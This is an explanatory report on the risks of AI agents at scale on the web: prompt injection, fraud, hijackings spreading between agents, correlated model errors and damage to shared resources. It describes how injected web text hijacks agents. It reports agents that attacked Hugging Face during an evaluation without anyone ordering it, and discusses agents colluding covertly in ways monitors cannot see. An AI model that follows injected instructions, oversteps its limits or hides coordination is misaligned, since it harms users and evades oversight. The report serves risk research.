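# Risks from large numbers of AI agents on the open internet: fraud, prompt injection, cyberattacks and damage to shared online resources

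## What AI agents do on the web, and what is feared

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a wallet or a code runner, that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks down into planning, acting and observing. The model writes out a next step, ordinary software turns that text into a click, a search or a payment, and the result goes back into the model as text, which it uses to work out the following step. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense.

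An agent can do only what its tools allow. Some tools come with the product. Others are add-ons, which are files or programs that give an agent a new ability, such as reading a calendar or trading a currency. Many products call these add-ons skills or tools, and people share them through public registries. An add-on is written by a stranger, and it often runs with whatever access the agent has. The operator is the company or person running the agent, and the user is the one it acts for. Somebody who runs an agent on a home computer is both operator and user.

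Most companies still tightly limit what their agents can do. Reid and colleagues asked marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups how they were using agents in mid-2026. They found mainly agents that help staff and produce work a person or a test can check, and customer-facing agents with narrow duties and strict limits. Companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Consumers face fewer restrictions. They can use open-ended personal agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes without approval from a risk department, and these agents have begun to appear as customers on services that companies built for people.

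### One errand

*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents may change the internet, gives the example of a user who asks for a plane ticket to New York next weekend within a budget and leaves the rest to the agent.

The agent first runs searches, opens airline and comparison sites, and perhaps reads a forum thread about which airport is less trouble. Nearly all of this text comes from people the user has never met, and the reviews and comments come from people the site's owner has never met either. All of it becomes part of the model's input before the agent spends any money.

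The agent then chooses an option. Sellers have always written to persuade, and now their reader is an agent that may read every line of the page. A poor choice loses the user some money or leaves them with a bad connection.

More can go wrong once the agent logs in, using a saved password or a session that is already open, because the site then treats its clicks as the user's own. The agent may be able to access past bookings, passport details and saved cards, while the text from the forum thread can still be in the model's input.

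The agent then pays, and the airline acts on the payment. Many purchases can't be refunded, so operators often require the user to approve them first. Waiting for approval takes away some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

Finally, the agent reports back. Most users see only this report, which the model that did the task writes from the same input. If something on a web page misled the agent, the report may well repeat the mistake in a confident tone.

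### Prompt injection

The danger peculiar to this arrangement is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent takes it as an instruction and acts against its user's wishes. For example, a recipe page might include a line asking any AI system that summarises it to finish with a fact about penguins. If the system complies, the result is harmless, but the site's author has steered a system that was supposed to be working for the user. An agent that follows an injected instruction is called a hijacked agent, and how much this matters depends on what the agent can access at that moment. An agent with no tools can do little beyond misinforming its user, whereas the flight-booking agent, once logged in, has access to the user's money and documents.

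This happens because a language model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page as one stream of text, and its output depends on all of it. The model has no built-in separation between commands and data, unlike a conventional program, in which typing "delete this file" into a spreadsheet cell deletes nothing. Developers label the parts of the stream and train models to give a web page less authority than the user. This helps, but the training only makes models tend to behave this way, and it can fail on wording that it did not cover. Tests of single agents have measured how often it fails.

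*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first description of "indirect" prompt injection and introduced the name. Perez and colleagues had earlier shown that users could override a model's instructions through what they typed, but in that case the attacker was the user. When an application fetches web pages or emails, the attacker can be someone who never touches the victim's system and only writes the text it fetches. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, and compared processing fetched text to running a stranger's program. The possible consequences they listed were stolen data, fraud, break-ins, malware, distorted summaries, systems made useless to their users, and injections that copy themselves from one mailbox to the next.

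Much of that list was a forecast in early 2023, when few assistants could do more than search and summarise, and the systems they tested are long out of date. Two of their observations still hold. First, the systems did not clearly separate data from instructions, and agents have the same weakness. Second, the attack takes less skill and money than most earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model. Such a cheap attack becomes more attractive as the number of potential victims grows.

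Agents can be tricked without prompt injection. A fake shop with a false price can fool an agent the same way it fools a person, by giving it wrong information, whereas an injection gives the agent instructions. Some cases are a bit of both, such as a product page that says it is the right choice for all AI shoppers. The distinction matters, though, because an agent that never followed instructions on web pages could still be misled by false information on them.

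### The digital commons

Agents also use the digital commons, which are non-profit online resources open to all and maintained by shared effort, such as wikis, open-source code, archives and public forums. An airline can require a login to its site, block visitors or charge them, and it earns money when an agent buys a ticket. A volunteer-run wiki usually earns nothing from a visit, and restricting access would defeat its purpose.

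Economists use the term "public good" for something that is open to everyone and that one person's use does not diminish, like the light from a lighthouse. The text of an encyclopedia article fits that description, since a million readers leave it unchanged. Shared resources like this can still deteriorate, because keeping them online and accurate depends on servers with limited capacity and volunteers with limited time. A program that repeatedly downloads an archive uses up server capacity, and a plausible but worthless bug report uses up volunteers' time, because somebody must read it to find out that it is worthless.

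Some of this load comes from crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages in bulk, rather than from agents that act on a site for a user. A site's operator may find it hard to tell the two apart.

### The research call of June 2026

In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), published on 11 June, Google DeepMind announced a call for multi-agent safety research worth up to $10 million. Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British nonprofit; and ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the call. The premise was that millions of agents built by different organisations would soon negotiate and trade with one another, while most safety evaluations still tested one model at a time.

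Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out a research agenda in four parts. Sandboxes and testbeds come first because the funders regard them as the bottleneck. Existing experiments rely heavily on stylised games and simulated social settings, and the funders want populations of current models that interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory and budgets. The science of agent networks covers how attacks pass between agents, how failures cascade, and whether a population can change its behaviour abruptly as it grows. Work on agent infrastructure would stress-test the systems agents use to identify themselves, build a reputation and make binding commitments. The funders want this done early because the protocols now spreading favour usefulness over security and will be hard to replace once everybody depends on them. Oversight and control includes detecting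 collusion, tracing a failure to its source, and building circuit breakers that slow a population of agents down.

According to the agenda, most current cases involve teams of agents under a single actor, and the mixed populations that worry the funders are only beginning to appear. The funders also expect market forces to solve some of the problems without their help. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* limits grants to $1 million, so the whole sum would pay for about ten of the largest. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in autumn, and the foundation had announced no awards on its blog by 26 October. So far the call is evidence of what its funders fear, but it has not produced any findings about agents.

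In *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* (Heaven, 2026), an article for MIT Technology Review, Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's research on safety and alignment, argued that agents which work without oversight and take instructions from other agents create a whole new class of risk. He compared them to human institutions, which achieve things no individual can. Scams, prompt injections and cyberattacks already exist, so for these the novelty would have to lie in the number and speed of the attacks and in how they combine. Whether large numbers of agents make that difference still has to be argued and tested, since, as Shah said, "there just isn't really a field of research" on the subject yet.

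In June, Shah thought it would be a few more months before there were enough agents across the economy for the risks to be a real concern. Google DeepMind has an interest on both sides, since its parent company sells agents and made them a centrepiece of its developer conference in May.

A single agent can do damage on its own if it holds too many passwords or its spending limit is out of date. Reid and colleagues, who study groups of agents, caution that governing even one agent is an unsolved problem, and that researchers often disagree about how to describe an agent's failures or measure how often they occur.

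### Misuse, hijacking and accident

Discussions of "AI agent risk" tend to group together three situations that have little in common except the technology. In misuse, a person uses an agent to do harm, as when a fraudster has one write to thousands of strangers. In hijacking, an outsider turns the agent against a user who gave it a harmless task, usually through prompt injection or a malicious add-on. In the third situation, the agent causes harm that nobody intended.

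A single agent can cause an accident of this last sort. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices partway through a negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Large numbers of agents can cause other problems. If many shopping agents watch the same prices, a small cut by one seller may bring all of them at once. The seller raises its price to cope, they all leave for the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. Agents that share a model, an add-on or a source of information may also go wrong in the same way at the same time, which is called a correlated failure. Many agents can also overload a wiki, even if each request is reasonable.

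Real attacks have come from both misuse and accident. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an espionage campaign that a hacking group ran with Anthropic's Claude, and an attack on the company Hugging Face that OpenAI agents carried out while under evaluation, without any person ordering it.

The distinction matters because it determines who can help. A fraudster will not install safeguards and can switch models if one refuses, so stopping the fraud is up to model providers, banks and the police. When an agent is hijacked, its user and operator both want the attack to fail, and they can limit what the agent can access. When nobody intended harm, each operator may have acted sensibly, and the remedy may have to come from the shared site or market. An incident can also belong to two categories, since a criminal's agents can plant the instructions that hijack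 other people's agents. Loss figures labelled "AI-enabled" rarely separate these categories.

### The kinds of evidence

Counts of agents and their traffic indicate scale, but they depend on distinguishing agents from crawlers and people, and they do not measure harm. Formal arguments can establish that large numbers of agents would make matters worse under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate a cause. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers tried and how long they kept trying, and it does not measure how often anyone attempts the attack outside the laboratory.

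Studies of live systems such as Moltbook, a social network for agents, are more realistic than experiments but less controlled, so an observer often cannot tell whether a post came from an agent acting alone or from a person prompting it. Official fraud figures count actual victims and losses, but victims seldom know what software they were dealing with. Incident reports give the most detail about how a particular attack unfolded. They usually come from the company that was attacked or whose model was used, and they cover only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

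## How many agents there are

In its research call, Google DeepMind assumed that millions of agents would soon be dealing with one another. Axios' *The bot population bomb* quotes the investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan, who thinks any meaningful use of agents would lead "to a trillion agents very quickly". Neither number comes from a count, and it isn't obvious what to count.

A person might install one agent and give it twenty errands a day. Each errand may start a new copy of the model, and that copy may start helpers of its own. Gas Town, a project by the programmer Steve Yegge, coordinates dozens of coding agents, according to Axios. The same person could have one agent, twenty or several hundred, depending on whether we count installations, errands or running copies. The companies that run the models could count some of these, but most public figures come from network and security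 companies, which count requests. A request is a single message asking a server for a page, an image or another file, and one errand can produce hundreds.

### How a website recognises an agent

People, crawlers and agents all send a website the same kind of request, so the site's operator has to infer which of them sent each one.

The easiest clue to what software sent a request is the user-agent string, a line of text that normally comes with the request and names the software. OpenAI's training crawler uses the name GPTBot, for example, while ChatGPT-User fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. But the sender can put anything in this line, and many bots give the name of an ordinary browser. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports that 78.6% of bot traffic carried Chrome's name in June 2026, compared with 68.3% of human traffic. It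 draws on public data from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web.

Other programs pose as well-known AI bots because many sites let those bots through. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that a "significant portion" of requests identified as ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from someone else's machines. Figures from DataDome, another security company, suggest a smaller problem. TechIntelPro reports that DataDome caught 16.4 million requests posing as Meta's crawler. But even for Perplexity's bot, which had the highest rate of impersonation, only about 2.4% of requests were fake.

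Network addresses help to expose impostors, since a request in OpenAI's name should come from one of OpenAI's addresses. They are much less useful for identifying personal agents. An agent that runs on a home computer or inside the user's own browser shares the user's address, so it will be counted as a person if the count is based on addresses. An employee whose browsing passes through a company server in a data centre may likewise be counted as an agent.

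A cryptographic signature is better evidence. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public one. Signatures are very hard to forge, but a request without one may still come from an agent, and so far most agents don't identify themselves this way or any other. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions Arkose Labs observed from July to September 2026 carried no verified identity. Arkose sells software that sorts good agents from bad ones, so it benefits if customers believe that agents are hard to identify. Its percentage covers only sessions that Arkose had already recognised as agents and judged harmless. Meta's personal agent, Muse, may account for much of that percentage, because it appears to websites as a Chrome browser and its sessions rose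 more than thirtyfold in September.

The remaining signal is behaviour, such as how fast a visitor fills in a form or moves between pages. Behaviour gives only a probability, and unusual software can skew it. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from one agent, Instinct, as medium or high risk because the agent used techniques common among fraudsters, but it linked none of those sessions to an attack. Some browsers with a built-in agent also let the user and the agent take turns on the same page, so some visits cannot be labelled simply "human" or "agent".

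### What the traffic figures count

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced in a post reprinted by FlowingData (2026) that bot traffic had passed human traffic for the first time, and credited the growth of "agentic traffic". Wheatley's (2026) headline, *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, described all of these bots as AI agents. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare similarly wrote in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold, citing as evidence that more than half of traffic was non-human. Non-human traffic includes search engines, price scrapers and training crawlers, most of which are unrelated to agents.

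Even the share of traffic that comes from bots depends on which requests are counted. Fortune (2026) reports 57.5% of requests for web pages, from Cloudflare, and 53% from the security company Thales. TechnologyChecker, also using Cloudflare's data, reports 35.49% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. Both Cloudflare figures can be right, because a person's browser also requests a page's images, fonts and scripts, while many crawlers take only the text. People therefore make up a larger share of all requests than of page requests. FlowingData remarked that bots had accounted for only 30% of traffic nine months before. That matches the share of all requests, which had reached just 35% by June, so most of the apparent jump seems to come from switching measures.

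Humans already made less than half of page requests in 2025. Search Engine Journal, using Cloudflare's data, put their share at 47% on 2 December, and PPC Land reported 43.5% for the whole year.

Cloudflare's breakdown of AI bots by purpose is a starting point for finding agents within this traffic. Its "user action" category covers bots that access content "as part of a task or action directed by a user", according to Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review*. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* reports that this category made up 3.66% of AI crawler requests in the third quarter, about double its share a year earlier. Training accounted for 47.62%, crawlers with several purposes for 38.86%, and search for 8.26%.

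The 3.66% is too high because it includes chatbots that open a page to answer a single question, but also too low because it omits agents that look like Chrome. It also seems to omit some bots that identify themselves. Claude-User, which fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude, made about two-fifths as many requests as Google's main crawler in September. Google's crawler made 23.8% of AI crawler requests that quarter, so Claude-User alone should have made roughly 10%.

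A steep rise in measured agent traffic may also reflect a change in how the counting software labels requests. On 24 September, the bot share jumped by about two percentage points worldwide, with rises on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, since people and bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to change their habits overnight. Claude-User rose from under 3.11% of verified-bot requests in May to 10.78% in June, probably because Cloudflare had begun to verify it.

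*The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (DataDome, 2026) counted 17.7 billion "AI agent requests" from April to June, 45% more than in the previous quarter. According to Digiday (2026), the total includes Meta's training crawlers. ChatGPT-User, by contrast, fetches pages for people, and TechIntelPro reports that it made up 19.1% of the traffic from leading AI bots in February. If that share held across the 12.2 billion requests of the first quarter, ChatGPT fetched about 25 million pages a day for its users from the sites of DataDome's customers, some 400 companies. These figures support the word "millions" for pages fetched on users' behalf. But many of those fetches were for one-off chatbot answers, and nobody can calculate the number of agents from the number of pages.

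HUMAN Security defines agents more narrowly, as systems that navigate pages, complete forms and carry out transactions. These made up 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic it saw in December 2025, against 74% for training crawlers and 24% for scrapers that fetch current information for AI products. Its much-repeated figure of 7,851% growth in a year started from what the company calls a very low base. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes a figure of "about 2%" from the company as a share of all online traffic, which would be a far larger quantity. HUMAN's report supports the figure only as a share of AI-driven traffic.

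These figures go out of date quickly. HUMAN saw agent traffic fall by 4.3% in May 2026, then rise by 27% in August. Traffic tripled in September, when Muse entered HUMAN's ranking in first place. The launch of Muse changed the total more than the preceding months of gradual adoption had. By October, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 90% of agent traffic.

### Shopping and paying

Most agent traffic is for looking things up. In August, 80% of it went to product and search pages, 7.1% to account pages and 5.5% to login pages, according to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). Checkout and payment pages received 2.1%, close to the 2.3% for 2025 as a whole. HUMAN's customers pay it to protect these pages, and its sample leans heavily towards shops, media and travel sites.

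The share of errands that end in a purchase may be higher or lower than one in fifty. An agent comparing suitcases might open forty pages and then visit one checkout, so checkouts can be a small share of traffic even if a large share of errands end there. But an agent that reaches the checkout may leave the payment to its user, or the shop may turn it away, as HUMAN's customers did with 21.9% of agent traffic in August.

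Payment companies can count agents' purchases, which page visits can't measure, if something distinguishes an agent's payments from its user's. For instance, Muse pays with one-time card numbers through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, according to Stacked Marketer's *The agent is now the customer, and search is keeping the conversation*. Stripe should be able to count those purchases directly.

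Figures from sellers and their suppliers mostly show how widely agents have spread. Arkose, which sells bot detection, says that 65.2% of its customers had seen agents at logins, registrations, checkouts or similar points by the end of September, but this counts a customer that saw a handful of agents the same as one that saw thousands. At John Lewis, a British department store chain, the share of searches coming from AI agents rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year. John Lewis has less to gain from a high number than Arkose does, but it has the same difficulty recognising agents, and its figure covers only searches, which just involve reading.

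### What agents' tools can do

Web traffic leaves out much of what agents do, such as editing files on a programmer's computer. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined agents' tools instead. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and so isn't selling a detection product.

The study covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools, such as searching for tickets or sending cryptocurrency. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star from a user, then added entries from Smithery, a public registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and used a language model to filter out documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers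 offering 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

Half of the tools (50.6%) are only for reading, 13.4% are for reasoning and 36% are for taking action. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein attributes the shift to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Tools with such open-ended access make up 14% of the collection but 45% of downloads.

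This is the best evidence available here that agents have moved from reading to acting, though "action" includes everything from saving a file on one's own laptop to making a bank transfer. Software work accounts for 90% of downloads, so much of the shift probably took place in programming rather than on the public web. But Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions, where a mistake can be costly and hard to reverse.

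Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A developer may download a tool and never use it, or use it thousands of times, and setting up a coding agent on a new machine can repeat a download. The data also has gaps. Stein could match downloads to only 3,854 of the servers, and connectors built into a chatbot don't appear. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

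### Agents that deal with other agents

None of these sources gives the total number of agents. Agents may well run millions of tasks a day already, given how many pages ChatGPT alone fetches, but that is an extrapolation. There is slightly better evidence on how many agents take actions rather than only read. The agents HUMAN sees on websites mostly read, while most of the tools that developers download can make changes.

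The arguments about large populations depend more on how many agents deal with agents that belong to someone else, and this is the least measured number. A shop's records may show that an agent asked for a discount. HUMAN's categories describe the page the agent visited, so they would be the same whether a person, a fixed price list or the shop's own agent answered. Two agents that negotiate by email may leave no trace in web traffic.

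Stein's classification includes tools for working with other agents, but these cover both one developer's team of agents and agents run by strangers. The two cases carry different risks, because a developer can shut down their whole team, but nobody can shut down a group of agents run by many different people. Agents are also hard to count on Moltbook, where they supposedly meet in public, because its membership is disputed. Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents on purpose, so any contact between companies' agents and other people's would mostly have been unplanned, and quite possibly unrecorded.

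## Why large numbers might make things worse: the arguments

Nobody knows how many agents there are or how often they interact, so the case for worrying about large numbers of them is still mostly theoretical. It consists of five arguments, about the cost of fraud, the spread of hijacking, errors that many agents share, the overuse of free resources, and abilities that only groups of agents have. Each argument depends on a quantity that is measurable in principle.

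### Two lists of risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for example by overusing a shared resource. Collusion is when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers' agents keep prices high. The report lists seven factors that make these failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, feedback between agents that adapt to one another, difficulty making believable commitments, emergent agency, and security weaknesses that arise only among many agents.

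*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on attackers. It lists eleven classes of threat, including swarm attacks, cascades and social dilemmas, and includes the people around the agents as part of the system, so a phishing email to an agent's developer is in scope. The list is more useful than Hammond and colleagues' scheme for deciding what to defend, but an accident among well-meaning operators is easier to place in their scheme.

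Both works argue that testing each agent separately cannot show that a group of them is safe. That is surely right as a general point. For example, a bank can safely let any one customer withdraw their savings, but not all of them on the same morning.

Neither list shows how likely any of this is. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deliberately include threats that few people have yet observed. They also argue that agents could coordinate in ways that look innocent even to an observer who reads every message. If they are right, a lack of observed problems is weak evidence of safety, but it is also hard to say what evidence would count against their claim.

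### Cheaper fraud

A fraudster who is in it for the money will keep approaching strangers as long as the average takings per target exceed the cost per target. If p is the share of targets who pay, V the takings from each victim and c the cost of approaching one target, the fraud pays when

pV > c

and the break-even success rate is c/V. The argument adds the premise that agents lower c by much more than they lower p or V.

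Suppose each victim loses $500. If approaching a target costs $5, the fraud breaks even when one target in 100 pays. If it costs 5 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. Frauds that used to lose money become profitable, and criminals can afford to pursue people they once ignored, such as those with small savings or speakers of less common languages.

Agents can save fraudsters money by talking to the people who reply to a scam. These conversations could occupy a fraudster for weeks, but an agent can hold them for the price of the computing. Agents save little on sending the first message, because bulk email was almost free long before they existed. The cost of fraud should therefore fall most for romance and investment scams, which depend on long conversations, and least for text messages containing a link. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make a similar argument about cyberattacks, which they expect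 to come within reach of smaller states and non-state groups.

Defenders can automate too. In the example, a filter that stopped 99% of the fraudster's messages would cut p a hundredfold and cancel the entire saving. The fraudster also has to collect the money, which often requires bank accounts in other people's names, and it isn't obvious that agents make those much cheaper. If a gang can cash out at most a hundred $500 payments a month, it can't earn more than $50,000 in that time, however many people its agents talk to. This limit seems harder to get around than the filter, since a fraudster can keep rewording a message until it gets through.

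If the argument is right, the number of victims should rise, and much of the increase should involve small losses and people whom fraudsters used to leave alone. If fraud is instead limited by how much criminals can cash out, attempts will multiply while total losses stay roughly flat, and criminals will pay more for usable bank accounts.

### Spread from one agent to another

Suppose a hijacked agent reaches n other agents, and each of them has a probability q of becoming hijacked as a result. The first agent then produces nq further cases on average, those produce (nq)² more, and so on. The outbreak grows only if

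nq > 1

Epidemiologists apply the same rule to diseases, where nq is the reproduction number.

Suppose n is 20. If q is 4%, nq is 0.8, and 100 hijacked agents lead to 80 more, then 64, then 51. The outbreak dies out after about 500 cases, including the original 100. If q is 6%, nq is 1.2, and the same 100 lead to 120 more, then 144. The fiftieth round would add about 900,000 cases, if enough agents were left to hijack. A small improvement in resistance can therefore make a very large difference, but only if it brings nq below 1.

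The formula does not include the total number of agents, so an outbreak of this kind can happen among a few thousand agents in constant contact but not among a billion that never exchange messages. Large numbers matter mainly if they bring more contacts, and Hammond and colleagues expect networks of agents to be larger, denser and faster than networks of people. The total number also limits how far an outbreak can spread, but this limit offers little protection, since at 1.2 an outbreak needs only about 38 more rounds to become a thousand times larger.

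The average number of contacts can be misleading. Suppose that 99% of agents have 10 contacts and 1% have 1,000. The average is about 20, so a q of 4% looks safe. But the well-connected agents are also the most likely to receive a hostile message, and they pass it to 1,000 others. If contacts are otherwise random, the outbreak at first grows about 20-fold each round. Securing only that 1% would bring nq down to 0.4 or less.

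However, both n and q can change. Operators can restrict which agents theirs deal with, and since companies rarely connect agents on purpose, n may be close to zero for most agents today. Once somebody notices an outbreak, a model provider can also update every copy of its model within hours, far faster than any vaccination campaign. But agents can exchange messages in seconds, so fifty rounds could be over before anybody noticed. Simulations have produced outbreaks among agents, but the researchers who run them choose which agents come into contact.

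A direct test would trace hijackings on the live web and count how many further hijackings each hijacked agent caused. A large number of victims would not be enough to show that hijackings spread from agent to agent, because a thousand agents could all have read the same hostile web page. In that case, the harm stops when the page comes down.

### Errors that do not average out

The third argument is that agents' errors are related, because many agents run on a few models. Hammond and colleagues explain that only well-funded companies can afford to build the best models, and that even competing models learn from much of the same data. If agents' errors were unrelated, combining their answers should help in the same way that a crowd's average guess is often better than most of the individual guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low.

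Let s be the typical size of one agent's error (its standard deviation), N the number of agents, and r the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is

s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. For example, if a million agents each estimate the value of a used car with a typical error of $1,000, the average of their estimates is typically off by $1 when r is 0 and by $316 when r is 0.1. At the higher correlation, the average is only as accurate as one from ten independent agents, and adding another million agents would barely improve it.

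Measured correlations are well above 0.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By the formula, a million judges with the same correlation would be worth about 2.6 independent votes.

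*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even from different companies. The paper then simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the employers chose applicants at random.

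An obvious remedy is to mix models from different suppliers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave pairs of open models the same factual claims to judge and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of classifier, it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

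The arithmetic explains why. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, they both accept a share of

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will be accepted by both. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Replacing one model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers the figure to 6.3%, even if the correlation is still 0.36. So a more accurate second model may help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

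These studies measured judgements about fixed questions, claims and CVs. Agents that act over many steps, with different tools and users, may be less alike.

One reason to doubt that correlation does much harm is that it changes when failures happen rather than how many there are. Suppose each of a million agents fails on one day in a thousand. The average is 1,000 failures a day whatever the correlation. Unrelated failures would number between 900 and 1,100 on nearly every day, while perfectly correlated ones would hit all million agents on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days. When the harm adds up, as when shoppers overpay for suitcases, the long-run total is the same, and a fault that every agent shares may be easier to find and fix. Correlation is dangerous where damage grows faster than the number of failures. For example, a website that can handle 1,000 mistaken orders a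 day may not be able to handle a million at once.

Incident records could show how much agents' failures cluster. If the argument is right, failures should jump on the same days at unrelated companies that use the same model, especially just after a model update, but not at companies that use other models.

### Overuse of shared resources

In a 1968 essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin concluded that a commons needs either private owners or enforced rules that its users have agreed to.

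In symbols, a user gains b from one more use of the resource, which costs the resource c, and N users share that cost equally. The user's own share is c/N, so a self-interested user goes ahead whenever

b > c/N

even if c is greater than b and the group as a whole loses.

Large numbers of users multiply the use of a shared resource and weaken each user's motive for restraint. Suppose an online archive has 1,000 users who share its costs equally. Having an agent download a large part of the archive saves a user $1 but costs the archive $10 in server capacity and volunteers' time. The user bears only one cent of that cost, but if all 1,000 users do it once, each gains $1 and loses $10. With only nine users, each would bear $1.11 of the cost of their own download, more than the $1 it saves, and would have a reason to stop.

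On the web, the user's share may be even smaller than c/N. A company that copies an archive once and never needs it again bears none of the later cost. Someone who sends an agent on an errand may not know which sites it used.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, gave the best-known reply in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Real herdsmen, unlike Hardin's, can talk to each other and make rules. Ostrom collected cases of pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The arrangements that lasted usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users could change, monitoring, and penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders.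 Ostrom also found failures. Hardin later accepted that the tragedy was one of *unmanaged* commons.

The open internet meets some of these conditions better than others. A wiki is meant for everyone, so it has no natural boundary, and an operator whose agents are blocked can return under another name. Monitoring is easy, though, because a server can log every request automatically. The number of parties to an agreement may also be small, since Meta and OpenAI account for most of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security sees, and two companies are easier to bargain with than millions of users. A company that causes half the damage to a source its products depend on also has some reason to hold back. The advantage of having so few parties would disappear if people switched to agents running on their own computers.

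A site could test the argument by publishing what automated use costs it and watching whether operators cut back. If Hardin's reasoning is right, they won't until the site charges or blocks them. If Ostrom's is right, sites whose users help write and enforce the rules will hold up better than similar sites without such rules. Experiments with simulated commons are relevant to both predictions, though the agents in them can't leave and return under a new name.

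### Abilities that only a group has

Hammond and colleagues describe emergent capabilities, which a group has but none of its members has. Their example is a termite colony, which can build a mound although a single termite cannot. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take this idea much further. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents, without any company having built it.

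The argument starts from the premise that agents differ in their skills and tools, partly because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs. It also assumes that agents can find one another and hand over work at little cost. If a task needs a set of skills T, and the agents have sets S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ, the group can do the task when

T ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

even if no single agent has everything in T. In an illustration from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse them, and a coordinating agent writes the report. There is nothing dangerous about a financial report. The worry is that a dangerous ability could arise the same way, and that companies which test one agent at a time would miss it.

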